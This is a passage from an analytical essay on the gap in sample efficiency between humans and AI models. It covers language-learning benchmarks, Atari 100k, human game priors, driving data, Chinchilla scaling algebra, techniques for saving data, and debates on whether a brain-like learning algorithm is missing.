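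Later work confirms the weakness in everyday knowledge. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) describes a French model trained on 100 million words that scored between 49.9% and 51% on EWoK. The model did no better when given selected Wikipedia articles or facts from a dictionary, or when allowed to look things up during the test.

For grammar, the true gap is much smaller than the word counts suggest. Models trained on about as many words as a child hears learned a good deal of English grammar, but a learner 100,000 times less efficient than a child should have learned almost nothing from that many words. Everyday knowledge is different because children don't learn it mainly from sentences. They know that a dropped cup falls long before they have heard 100 million words, while a model trained only on text has to infer this from how people write about cups.

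The models also failed to learn reliably from what is in their prompts, a skill that matters for everything they might learn later. Charpentier and colleagues looked into testing them through prompts alone, without extra training for each task, but found that 100 million words of training data is too little for this. They cite earlier research in which the necessary circuits formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, roughly 10 to 20 times the number of words an adult from a talkative home has heard.

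The challenge equalises the amount of text but not the size of the learner. The organisers' main reference model has about 120 million parameters, roughly a millionth of the number of synapses in the brain, and smaller models need more data to reach the same performance.

### Two hours of Atari

Video games can be used to compare people and AI systems after the same amount of practice. The Atari 100k benchmark gives a program 100,000 actions, or about two hours of play, in each of 26 old games. According to *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026), the human players whose scores are used as the standard had the same limit on practice.

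*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) introduced EfficientZero, the first program to beat the human average on Atari games with two hours of play data. DQN, DeepMind's 2015 Atari program, needed 500 times as much play to reach comparable scores.

EfficientZero uses model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward while also learning to predict its surroundings, and practises inside those predictions. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that predicts the next state of the game and the reward for each action it considers. The system looks ahead along several imagined sequences of actions, chooses the most promising, and trains itself to make that choice directly. It also goes back over its old games with its improved predictions, so it can learn from the same two hours of play many times.

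On a scale where random play scores 0 and the human players score 1, EfficientZero V2 has a mean of 2.43 and a median of 1.29. It wins 15 games and people win 11. The mean flatters it, because *Breakout*, *Demon Attack*, *Asterix* and *Krull* alone supply more than half of the total. The gaps between individual games are enormous:

| Game | People | EfficientZero V2 |
|---|---|---|
| *Asterix* | 8,503 | 61,810 |
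| *Demon Attack* | 1,971 | 22,774 |
| *Crazy Climber* | 35,829 | 112,363 |
| *Ms. Pac-Man* | 6,952 | 2,251 |
| *Alien* | 7,128 | 1,558 |
| *Seaquest* | 42,055 | 1,974 |
| *Private Eye* | 69,571 | 100 |
| *Freeway* | 30 | 0 |

The program does best in fast games that reward it every few seconds. People beat it at games such as *Amidar*, *Battle Zone*, *Chopper Command*, *Frostbite*, *Hero* and *Kangaroo*. Many of their wins come in games where a player must explore a maze or carry out a long plan before scoring. In *Private Eye*, a detective must find clues and return them to the right places. Anyone who knows what a detective does can make sense of this task, but a program with no prior knowledge receives only coloured pixels and almost never reaches a reward by chance.

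More recent methods haven't closed these particular gaps. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (November 2026) reports best average scores of 1,205 on *Alien* and 292 on *Amidar*, compared with about 7,100 and 1,720 for people.

The two-hour figure counts only the program's real play. It leaves out the imagined sequences and the repeated study of old games, which take a great deal of computation. Counting only real play is right for a robot or a medical trial, where each real attempt is expensive. It is less clearly right for judging whether a program learns as people do, since nobody knows how much comparable rehearsal goes on in a player's head. The human players' two hours also leave out the lifetime of experience they brought to the game.

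### What people bring to a new game

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much that earlier experience helps. They built a simple game in which a character climbs ladders, avoids spikes and enemies, picks up a key and reaches a door, and they gave players no instructions. Then they made versions with the same layout and rules but different pictures, and had 120 new people play each one.

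| Version | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes |
| Ladders work in an unfamiliar way | 3.6 minutes |
| Plain blocks replace objects and ladders | 4.3 minutes |
| Background hides which surfaces can hold the player | 4.7 minutes |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 minutes |
| Platforms and ladders of the same kind all look different | 7.6 minutes |
| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 minutes |
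| All the visual cues about objects hidden at once | about 20 minutes |

These cues draw on what a player already knows, which statisticians call a prior. Nearly everyone who could see the key and the door fetched the key first. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of 120 did. With all the cues gone, people wandered almost at random, died about 40 times on average, and often finished only by memorising the route. The averages may understate the effect, since many players gave up on the hardest version and the researchers had to raise the pay to keep others going.

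A learning program took about the same time on a smaller version of the game whether or not the objects were recognisable, because it had started with no information about what keys or ladders were. It slowed down only when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its type of network has a built-in bias towards visual similarity. Hiding the cues had therefore done more than make the game harder to see.

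Visual knowledge made people about 11 times as fast in this game, which accounts for a large part of their advantage over the program, but not all of it. In an even simpler game, people needed about 3,000 key presses and the program about 4 million. People without the visual cues took 20 minutes, or about 60,000 key presses at the same pace. The program therefore needed about 65 times as many key presses as they did, even though their game was harder. These people still had other knowledge, such as that things fall down and that the left arrow key moves a character left. Programs have also improved since then. Three years later, EfficientZero was learning whole Atari games from 100,000 actions.

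Much of the knowledge that Dubey and colleagues hid comes from early childhood experience, and evolution may have supplied the rest. Babies seem to have a basic notion of objects at two months, but they recognise particular ones quickly only from 18 to 24 months. A player who finishes in two minutes is therefore also drawing on years of earlier data.

Prior knowledge can also mislead. Dubey and colleagues made a game that showed a robot and a princess, with hidden rewards elsewhere on the screen. People went straight to the princess, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

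A newer experiment, *Language and Experience* (2025), gave a machine some suitable knowledge to begin with. The median human participant solved nine of ten unfamiliar games within ten lives. A standard deep learning program didn't complete any levels, and language model agents never got past one level in any game. The paper's structured model, which works out how the objects in a game behave, solved all ten. That shows a machine can learn such games at human speed, but only with a design suited to them, and nobody has a comparable design for the real world.

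### Learning to drive

A teenager who practises driving for 20 to 30 hours at an average of 30 miles an hour covers 600 to 900 miles. By 2026, Waymo's cars had driven about 200 million miles on public roads without a driver, over 200,000 times as many. Tesla's customers had covered about 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving software, more than ten million times the teenager's total.

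These ratios are much smaller if we count the 16 years of experience a person has before learning to drive. A 16-year-old has been awake for about 90,000 hours, and has spent them judging distances, watching traffic and guessing what other people will do. At 30 miles an hour, Waymo's 200 million miles would take about 7 million hours, or about 75 times the teenager's waking hours. Tesla's miles would take about 3,700 times those hours, which is within Patel's range of a thousand to ten thousand. Waymo's road miles alone put it well below that range, though counting the billions of simulated miles it also trains on would bring it closer.

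None of these totals measures how much data a car needs, because the companies don't train on every mile and many of the miles come from cars that could already drive. Self-driving cars and new drivers are also held to different standards. Society lets a teenager with 20 hours of practice onto the road knowing that beginners crash more often, while Waymo has to satisfy regulators that its cars are safe with nobody at the wheel.

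Self-driving systems also need more data because the network that steers has to fit on the car's computer. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters at four bits each, or about one for every 3,000 of the brain's 100 trillion synapses. Tesla and Waymo can train much larger models in a data centre to simulate traffic, but those models are too big to run in the car. It is uncertain how much this limit matters, because a driver doesn't use the whole brain to steer.

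Counting the teenager's 16 years of experience makes the comparison fairer but doesn't explain how the teenager uses that experience. No developer has yet given a general-purpose model years of varied experience and then taught it to drive in 20 hours. Robotics has the same problem. Patel notes that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, whereas millions of hours of recorded demonstrations haven't been enough for AI to do complex, open-ended work with one. The hardware is the same, so the difference must lie in what the controller knows or how it learns.

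### Learning after training

A fully trained language model also has a very rich prior, so the fair comparison is between how quickly it and an educated adult learn something new.

An AI model can learn very quickly within a single conversation. A leading model that sees one example of an invented notation will often use it correctly, and it can work with unfamiliar software after reading the manual once. Researchers call this in-context learning, because the model adapts to the text in its prompt without changing its parameters. By this measure there is hardly any gap between the data that people and models need, although the model acquired this ability by training on far more text than a person ever sees.

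A skill that a model learns from its prompt disappears along with the prompt. To make such skills last, Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, let models learn by trial and error on 749 programming tasks and six text adventures, with the record of past attempts in the prompt, and then trained the lessons into the models' parameters. This kept at least 65% of the improvement, compared with 4% for ordinary training on the same records. The combined method needed at least 9.6 times fewer attempts than standard reinforcement learning to reach the same result. A model can extract a lesson from little experience, but the usual ways of storing that lesson in its parameters fail to use most of the information in the experience.

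This inefficiency makes it expensive to teach AI systems professional skills. In June 2026, Patel described an industry that recruits experts to produce work for AI companies, such as turning old documents into polished Word files, drafting realistic securities filings and writing market research. He estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who produce examples and write marking schemes, and that the industry already earns billions of dollars a year. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun makes the related complaint that paying experts to supply model answers gets "ridiculously expensive" as the range of questions widens, and that there are always more questions nobody has covered.

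This part of the gap is the hardest to explain by prior knowledge, because the model has already read more about law and programming than any lawyer or programmer. But Patel's evidence is about what companies buy, which may be much more than a model needs to become competent. A company that sells one model to a billion people will pay for thousands of extra examples so that the model handles rare cases reliably. Nobody has published a trial in which a person and a trained model learn the same profession from the same material.

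Games again come closer to a controlled test. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) compared college students, 21 to 30 for each game, with agents running on recent Claude models in games whose rules both had to discover. The best student reached a higher top score than any agent in all but two of the games, where an agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 did better. After a poor attempt, the top students set a new personal record on the next one 33% of the time, compared with 22% for the agents, which were more likely to repeat what they had just done. People did better when a game called for a new strategy, and agents did better when it called for long sequences of actions or exact calculation. Because these results compare each agent with the best of more than 20 students, the typical student's lead is probably smaller, and in some games there may be none.

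## Can larger models or better training close the data gap?

The brain has far more synapses than leading AI models have parameters, and larger models learn more from each token. Some people therefore think that a model as large as the brain would need about as little data as a person. This would explain why brains have more connections but learn from less data than models do. A lifetime provides limited experience, but evolution could add synapses that used some extra energy. Developers, in contrast, have had plenty of text and pay for every operation.

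The Chinchilla scaling law offers a way to check how much size could help. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the DeepMind paper that introduced it, predicts a model's pretraining loss with this formula:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with infinite size and data, because text is not perfectly predictable. A/N^a is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the loss added by its limited data. A, B, a, b and E are fitted constants, and the exponents a and b determine how fast the added losses shrink as N and D grow. With the original values, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, ten times as many parameters would divide the loss from limited size by 2.2, and ten times as much data would divide the loss from limited data by 1.9.

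### The most that size can save

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel uses this formula to argue that even making a model infinitely large would cut the data it needs only about tenfold. He starts from a compute-optimal model, one whose developer split a fixed amount of training compute between model size and data to get the lowest loss.

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so 1% more parameters cost the same as 1% more tokens. At the best division, both must also bring the same improvement, or the developer could do better by shifting compute from one to the other. Adding 1% to the parameters cuts the size error by about a per cent of its value, and adding 1% to the tokens cuts the data error by about b per cent. The best division is therefore where:

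a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the same condition with calculus. It makes the size error b/a times as large as the data error, so the two together are (1 + b/a) times the data error. In an infinitely large model, the size error disappears. The data error can then grow to (1 + b/a) times its old value without changing the loss, and since it is proportional to 1/D^b, the developer can reduce the data by a factor of:

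(1 + b/a)^(1/b)

With the original constants, this factor is 8.5. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) showed that those constants were wrong, because DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early and the original paper had rounded the results. They reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a published graph and got a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658, which lowers the factor to about 7. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fits the formula to a different collection of text and gets 0.353 for both exponents, which also gives a factor of about 7.

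Most of the saving comes early:

| Increase in size | Data saved, original constants | Data saved, corrected constants | Extra training compute, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.7 times | 3.5 times | 2.9 times |
| 20 times | 4.5 times | 4.1 times | 4.8 times |
| 100 times | 6.0 times | 5.3 times | 19 times |
| 1,000 times | 7.3 times | 6.3 times | 160 times |
| Infinite | 8.5 times | 7.1 times | Infinite |

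A model with one parameter for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses would be 20 times as large as today's leading models, but this would cut the data it needs by only a factor of four or five. For a model of that size trained on the 200 million tokens of language that Patel allows an adult, the corrected formula predicts the same loss as for a compute-optimal model with about 54 million parameters and 1.4 billion training tokens, which would be very weak.

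Patel starts from a compute-optimal model, which is open to question. Patel and Han later wrote that leading models are up to 100 times overtrained, because a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run. If that means 100 times the optimal number of tokens per parameter, such a model has a large size error and a small data error, so extra size can replace much more data. By the formula, an infinitely large model would then need 160 to 200 times less data. A factor of about 23 comes from returning to the compute-optimal balance, and the rest is Patel's original factor.

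It is unclear how many leading models are in this position. A model with 5 trillion parameters trained on 100 trillion tokens, both within Patel's estimates, would have 20 tokens per parameter, the optimal ratio in the corrected fit. The ratio is much higher if you count only the parameters that a mixture-of-experts model uses for each token. But even a 200-fold reduction in training data would be small compared with the 150,000-fold gap between Llama 4 Scout and an adult from a talkative home.

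### Beyond the range of the formula

DeepMind fitted the formula to models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. A brain has about 6,000 times as many synapses as the largest of these models had parameters, and an adult has taken in 1/25 as many tokens as the smallest training set contained. The brain therefore has about 500,000 synapses per token. The formula already fits badly for five training runs with more than 2.5 parameters per token. Besiroglu and colleagues left these runs out of their main fit because the losses were unexpectedly high and they could not explain why.

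*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the formula describes the original runs well, but that its errors also grow when researchers fit it to small runs and use it to predict runs with much more compute.

Patel's argument stresses that size and data affect the loss independently, which isn't quite true. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that increasing both together lowers the loss by more than the formula allows. They replaced the sum of the two errors with:

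(A/N^a + B/D^b)^k

When they fitted both versions to 134 smaller runs and predicted runs with larger models and more data, the change cut the average error from 5.17% to 0.70%. However, size still does not explain the data gap. The power k cancels out when comparing two models with the same loss, so Patel's algebra still works. Using the constants from one of their two main sets of runs, an infinitely large model would reduce the data needed by a factor of 7.7, and using those from the other, by only 2.7.

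All these formulas describe what happens when developers enlarge a certain kind of network and train it in a certain way. They are good evidence that simply enlarging today's models would be a poor way to save data. They don't rule out a training method that makes much better use of size, and they don't show whether the brain uses one. Patel says that people are on a different scaling curve, which could be due to how the brain learns, how its cells are connected or what it knows at birth.

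### Getting more from the same text

Developers have had little reason to use data efficiently while they could collect more of it, but that is changing. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) cites estimates that the amount of text on the web grows by about 3% a year, while pretraining compute grows fourfold each year.

The simplest way to stretch a fixed amount of text is to train on it more than once. According to *Repetition Mismatch* (2026), about four passes over the same text work as well as the same amount of new text, and further passes help less and less. The limit depends on the model and the text. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) reports that many more than four passes over carefully chosen German text still helped, especially for a larger model. Mixture-of-experts models start to memorise repeated text sooner than ordinary ones, according to *Data Scarcity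 and Model Sparsity* (2026). Repetition reduces the need for new text but doesn't save compute, because each pass uses as much as the last.

Kim and colleagues asked how good a model could get from a fixed amount of text if compute were unlimited. They used 200 million tokens of web text, the same amount as Patel's estimate for an adult. With ordinary settings, too many passes over the text made the model worse, and so did too many parameters. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The Chinchilla formula cannot predict this effect of size, because in the formula adding parameters never makes a model worse.

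Their remedy was much stronger weight decay, a standard technique that pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step and so makes memorising harder. The larger models needed about 30 times the usual amount. With this change, the loss kept falling as the models grew:

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02, with N in billions

The exponent for size is three times the original Chinchilla value, so loss fell much faster as the models grew, and it leveled off sooner. At 1.4 billion parameters, the loss is within 0.04 of what an infinitely large model would reach. The standard method would need 2.09 times as much text to match the 1.4-billion-parameter model and 2.29 times as much to match the infinitely large one. This is the most direct test of the size explanation so far. In this test, nearly all the benefit of size came long before the model was close to the size of a brain.

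Kim and colleagues got a larger gain from ensembles, by training several models on the same text with different random starting points and averaging their predictions. Three models with 300 million parameters each did better than the predicted limit for a single model of any size. This may be because a network tends to learn one of several useful patterns in the data, and networks with different starting points learn different ones. The standard method needs 3.75 times as much text to match the best ensemble, which had five models with 1.4 billion parameters each. For infinitely many models of infinite size, the estimate is 5.17 times.

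If each of the five models made about 16 passes over the text, as the settings for ensembles suggest, training them took around 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP, about 10,000 times as much as a single pass over the same text with a compute-optimal model. Running the result doesn't have to take a similar increase in compute, though. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight models generate new text, then trained a single small model on this text and the original. The small model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage over the best single model of its own size.

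The savings were similar at every amount of text the researchers tried, up to 1.6 billion tokens, but assuming they continue at trillions is an extrapolation. In a separate test, the researchers gave a finished Llama model extra training on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight, trained on 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6% across three mathematics tests, slightly above the 39.2% for one model trained on 73 billion. They call this a 17.5-fold saving, but the comparison favors the ensemble. Smaller batches and repeated passes had already raised the score on the 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 35.8%, and the model trained on 73 billion did not get those improvements.

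Other experiments support stronger weight decay. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty for repeated text to the Chinchilla formula and finds that strong weight decay cuts the penalty by about 70%. Researchers have since raised the total saving on 100 million tokens to about 12.9 times by training models in a chain, each learning partly from the one before, and combining the most useful ones.

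Yang and colleagues introduced a different approach in 2025, called synthetic bootstrapped pretraining. It finds pairs of similar documents in the training text, trains a model to write one document of each pair from the other, and then has that model write new documents for the main training run. Ordinary pretraining treats each document separately, so it makes little use of the fact that two may express the same idea. The researchers tested the method on models with 3 and 6 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens. It beat repeating the original text, and on question-answering tests it achieved up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much original text would bring. Finding the pairs, training the writer and generating the new documents all take extra compute.

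Lee and colleagues (2026) found a method that can also save compute. Before training a model on any language, they trained it on about 160 million tokens generated by cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change step by step according to a simple rule. Each sequence followed a different random rule, so the model had to infer the rule from the earlier steps to predict what came next. When later trained on ordinary text, code or mathematics, the model reached the same loss 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as a model without this preparation. Preparing it with ten times as many tokens of web text helped less. Most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers reset the attention layers, which let a network relate each token to earlier ones. The model had apparently learned a general way to infer rules, which is a small example of a useful prior that needs no human data.

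Multiplying the savings from larger models and better training gives a generous estimate of their combined effect. Returning from extreme overtraining to the compute-optimal balance reduces the data needed by a factor of about 23, infinite model size by 7, and the ensemble method at its limit by 5, for a combined factor of about 800. This estimate partly counts size twice and combines results from very different experiments. It would still leave a nearly 200-fold data gap between Llama 4 Scout and an adult. The model's wider knowledge accounts for part of that gap, and model-based reinforcement learning might reduce it further.

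### Gwern's proposal for a brain-sized network

The pseudonymous writer Gwern thinks the brain's size might matter much more if developers trained large networks differently. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), Gwern argues that current models learn too cautiously. They quickly reduce their errors by memorising facts and superficial patterns, then keep refining that approach, which makes them knowledgeable but prone to odd mistakes. A network that learned as people do would memorise much less and find the underlying rule more often.

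The idea builds on grokking, an effect researchers have observed in small networks. A network learning a type of arithmetic first memorises all its training examples and fails on new ones. If training continues long enough, it may find a general method and begin to answer new problems correctly. Gwern's explanation is that the memorised solution works only for a narrow range of parameter values, so random movement during training eventually carries the network out of that range. General solutions are simpler and work for a wider range of values, so the network tends to stay with one once it finds it.

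Gwern proposes making this happen sooner by repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move at each step. Large steps would "catapult" the network out of a poor solution, and smaller ones would let it settle into a better one. The network would need more than 10 trillion parameters, and possibly 100 trillion, so that smooth routes connected different solutions. It would train on only about 100 million words of text, chosen to be as varied as possible.

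Nobody has tried this at close to the proposed size. Gwern finds essentially no research on language models with more than 10 trillion parameters trained this way, and rates the whole idea "unlikely". One pass over 100 million words with 100 trillion parameters takes about 8 × 10^22 FLOP, so the largest training runs of 2025 used enough compute for around 5,000 passes. Memory and training speed would be bigger obstacles than compute. Developers would need to hold a model 20 times the size of today's leading ones in memory, and much of the training would have to happen step by step, which makes a large cluster of chips less useful. Gwern also expects the network to do badly until late in training, so early results would look like failures.

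Smaller tests are possible. One would train small models on arithmetic and measure them only on the hardest problems, to see whether the new method changes the exponent of the scaling law. The method might look worse at first but improve faster. Another test would check whether the method makes a small image classifier resist the tiny changes to a picture that can fool such models. Gwern argues that no rival theory predicts this resistance merely from an unusual learning-rate schedule, so a clear success would be informative.

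Gwern considers Kim and colleagues' work consistent with the proposal because they too used large networks, many passes over the data and strong restraints on memorising. The support is weak, because their gains levelled off with size and their larger models did best with lower learning rates, whereas Gwern's method relies on high ones. The chain method that needs 12.9 times less data is closer to Gwern's, since it varies the learning rate in cycles, but it does so to collect different models and combine their predictions. Its models have 1.8 billion parameters, about 18 per token of text, whereas Gwern's largest network would have several hundred thousand per token.

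### Better learners or better text?

At least in small models, progress so far has come more from choosing better text than from learning more from the same text. Patel and Han experimented with training methods and text from 2019 to 2025 and scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. At 10^19 FLOP, better text made training 12 times as compute-efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as compute-efficient. The two gains hardly depended on each other, since adding their effects explained 88% of the variation in scores.

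The text changed a great deal in those years. The 2019 collection had about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. Collections in 2025 drew on the whole web and used trained classifiers to select the text most likely to improve a model. Open models catch up with closed ones within about four months, by one estimate, and Patel sees this as another sign that data is important. Competitors can train on a leading model's answers, but they can't see the techniques its developer used in training.

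A model that gets better text hasn't become a better learner, so only the 3.7-fold gain reflects improvements in the models and their training, and that gain is a saving in compute. If it divides evenly between parameters and tokens, as in compute-optimal training, the models of 2019 needed about 1.9 times as many tokens as those of 2025. At that pace, a thousandfold reduction in tokens would take more than 60 years. This fits Patel's view that sample efficiency has improved little, but the past pace is a poor guide to how fast it could improve. Kim and colleagues made a larger saving in a single project, mostly with techniques known for decades, because they set out to save data and were willing to use more compute to do it.

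Patel and Han also warn against concluding that research on models mattered little. They think its main contribution was to make very large training runs possible, by keeping them from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Small experiments can't measure that benefit. OpenAI's faster fall in pretraining loss in 2026 doesn't settle the question either, because a company's loss depends on its text, methods and compute together.

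Better text may also matter less for large models, which have room to learn from poor text without losing what they learn from good text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) tested this with a random sample of 670 million tokens from the web and five filtered versions of it. Small models did better on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the whole sample after many passes. Some even improved when the researchers added documents with their words in random order, presumably because words that appear together still reveal something about their meaning. The paper estimates that filtering a collection of 240 trillion tokens could stop being useful at about 10^30 FLOP, some 2,000 times the largest training runs of 2025. Until then, careful selection should keep saving compute, though a fixed supply of text limits how much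 more developers can gain from it.

Patel and Han did not test whether text written by AI can extend that supply. If it can't, they expect the main source of progress in pretraining to stall, though they see no particular sign of this. They also relay AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that automated researchers might speed up the search for better training text, because it mostly involves trying many versions and measuring which one produces the best model.

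## Does the data gap show that a learning algorithm is missing?

On a generous estimate, a larger, better-trained language model would still need nearly 200 times as much text as an adult. People draw opposite conclusions from this kind of gap. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) argues that the brain uses an undiscovered type of learning algorithm. Whoever finds it, Byrnes argues, could train human-level AI on about one gaming graphics card, so progress could be very sudden. Yarrow Bouchard agrees that something fundamental is missing but concludes that AGI is a long way off because nobody knows how to supply the missing piece. In *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, Samuel Knoche (2026) argues that both are wrong and that known methods, most of which use more computation, can close most of the gap.

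Byrnes and Bouchard disagree less than they seem to. When Knoche called their conclusions nearly opposite, Byrnes replied that the two views were compatible, and Knoche changed the wording. In 2025 Byrnes wrote that AGI was "probably" 5 to 25 years away, and Bouchard also considers it very unlikely in the next several years. They disagree mainly about the danger, because Byrnes expects AI far beyond human ability to follow very soon after the discovery.

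### From one brain to one graphics card

Byrnes takes the cortex as proof that a better algorithm exists. The cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units with roughly six layers each, and he thinks they all run roughly the same learning algorithm, starting from random settings. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers do, and nobody has turned any of them into a program that does what a cortex does. This one brain design, which evolution has changed little since our common ancestor with chimpanzees, was enough for people to invent farming, computers and rockets. Byrnes infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core that language models lack.

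With so much money at stake, one might expect somebody to have found such an algorithm already if it existed. Byrnes replies that some good ideas, such as wheels on suitcases, came late for no clear reason. He also noted in 2025 that a million-dollar prize had not been enough to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, and that many proofs look elegant once found. He expects people to discover the new algorithm, with language models only assisting them, much as ordinary programming tools do.

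His estimate of the computation comes from an earlier essay, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), which starts from Carlsmith's count of spikes and chooses low values:

10^14 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second × 1 FLOP per spike = 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s

Carlsmith had allowed up to ten times as many synapses and 100 times as many FLOP per spike. Byrnes thinks even 10^14 FLOP/s is probably too high, because a program that does the same job as a circuit needs far less computation than a simulation of the circuit. For example, the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console, ran at about 3 megahertz. Emulating it almost perfectly takes a PC a thousand times as fast, but 25-megahertz PCs could play the same games well enough. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card performs 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Byrnes gives a 75% chance that one PC with this card could run human-level AI at human speed,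 once researchers have had a few years to refine the algorithm.

To train such a system, the card would also have to work through something like a childhood. Twenty years is 6.3 × 10^8 seconds:

10^14 FLOP/s × 6.3 × 10^8 seconds ≈ 6 × 10^22 FLOP

Byrnes guesses a little lower in *Foom & Doom 1*, at a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute, or about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. The largest training runs of 2025 used about 20,000 times more. A single RTX 4090 would still need nearly eight years, even at full speed. Byrnes expects researchers to use about ten H100s, which could finish in about three weeks, and he thinks tens of thousands of groups worldwide could afford that.

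In the discussion of Knoche's post, Byrnes explains that he bases this low figure less on sample efficiency than on his estimate of how much computation the brain does. The data gap alone therefore gives little support to the gaming-card estimate. If the brain performs 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range, it performs 6 × 10^25 FLOP over a childhood. Only large companies could afford that much computation, even with an algorithm that learns from as little data as a person does.

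Sample efficiency still affects the result, because an algorithm that needed a thousand childhoods of experience would take a thousand times as much computation. Byrnes notes that raising an engineer to age 20 takes only about 20 times as much computation as one year of the engineer's work. Karnofsky put the equivalent ratio for AI, between training a system and running it for a year, at several hundred million. Byrnes has no good explanation for the difference except that the algorithms are different.

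Memory may be a tighter limit than arithmetic. Byrnes first thought that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of information, which would fit on the card. After a reader pointed to Kim Peek, who supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books, Byrnes raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, about four times what the card holds. A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* calculates that a model with 10^14 synapses would need data 100 times faster than the card can fetch it, so running one would take 100 cards. Jacob Cannell, who wrote about the brain's energy efficiency, estimates that training one would take around 1,000 cards. Byrnes expects a good program to store the brain's knowledge much more compactly than synapses do. But even if Cannell is right, most of Byrnes's forecast would still hold, because 1,000 cards is a tiny fraction of what leading developers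 use.

### How sudden would it be?

Byrnes expects that getting from the new approach's first impressive results to superintelligence will take at most about 30 person-years of research and at most two calendar years. Language models became useful early because they imitate human text, but a brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did when it learned board games without human examples. Byrnes argues that by the time such a system could do any useful intellectual work, it would have nearly everything it needed to surpass people.

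A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* replies that the first brain-like system would probably be crude. A 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet researchers took many years to get from that core to the models of 2025. If the first brain-like system needed 1,000 times as much computation as a human upbringing, it would take 6 × 10^25 FLOP on Byrnes's estimate of the brain and about 10^27 on Cotra's, which is data-centre scale. Developers could also get useful results sooner by combining the new method with language models. The commenter therefore expects someone to automate large parts of AI research on a big cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

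This objection is persuasive, since companies already own the data centres and would have good reason to use them. If it is right, the last stage of Byrnes's forecast would be less sudden, but the discovery itself would be no easier to predict.

### Did evolution do the pretraining?

Many people defend AI's need for data by arguing that evolution trained the human brain in advance. Taken literally, this can't be right, because the genome is too small. It has about 3 billion base pairs, and each can be one of four kinds, which takes two bits to record:

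3 × 10^9 base pairs × 2 bits = 6 × 10^9 bits, or 750 megabytes

Patel makes this argument in *The data black hole at the center of AI* and puts the genome at 3 gigabytes. That figure is four times too high, but correcting it doesn't change the conclusion. At 16 bits per parameter, a model with five trillion parameters takes up 10 terabytes, more than 13,000 times the genome's actual size. The genome has only about one bit for every 17,000 synapses in the brain, and it also has to specify the rest of the body. Parents therefore can't pass on a trained network.

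Genomes can pass on compact instructions for building a brain. In a 2019 paper, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador used the genome's size to argue that animals inherit a great deal. Some can walk or hunt soon after birth, so the genome must contain short wiring rules that produce useful behaviour. Short rules can also help a machine learn. The cellular automata that sped up the later training of language models come from programs far smaller than a genome.

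Patel thinks evolution probably found good settings for the brain's learning process and good loss functions, the formulas that score a learner's errors. Knoche agrees that "evolution" is not an explanation until someone identifies what it supplied. Any wiring, rewards or learning rule it supplied has to fit in the same 750 megabytes, and an engineer might be able to write it down without repeating evolution's search. This supports Byrnes's view that the missing piece could be simple, but even a short program can take a very long search to find.

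Evolution is also a poor explanation for why models need so much data after pretraining. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, argued this in an interview with Patel in November 2025. Evolution could have prepared people to see and move, but mathematics and programming are too recent for that, and people still learn them reliably from far fewer examples than models do. Sutskever concluded that models generalise dramatically worse than people, meaning that what they learn carries over less well to new situations. He expected a system that learns like a person to arrive in about 5 to 20 years, almost the same range as Byrnes gave.

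Sutskever's argument rules out an inherited talent for programming. It is a weaker argument against inherited abilities that people can use in programming, such as keeping track of objects or planning a sequence of actions.

### Inborn rewards

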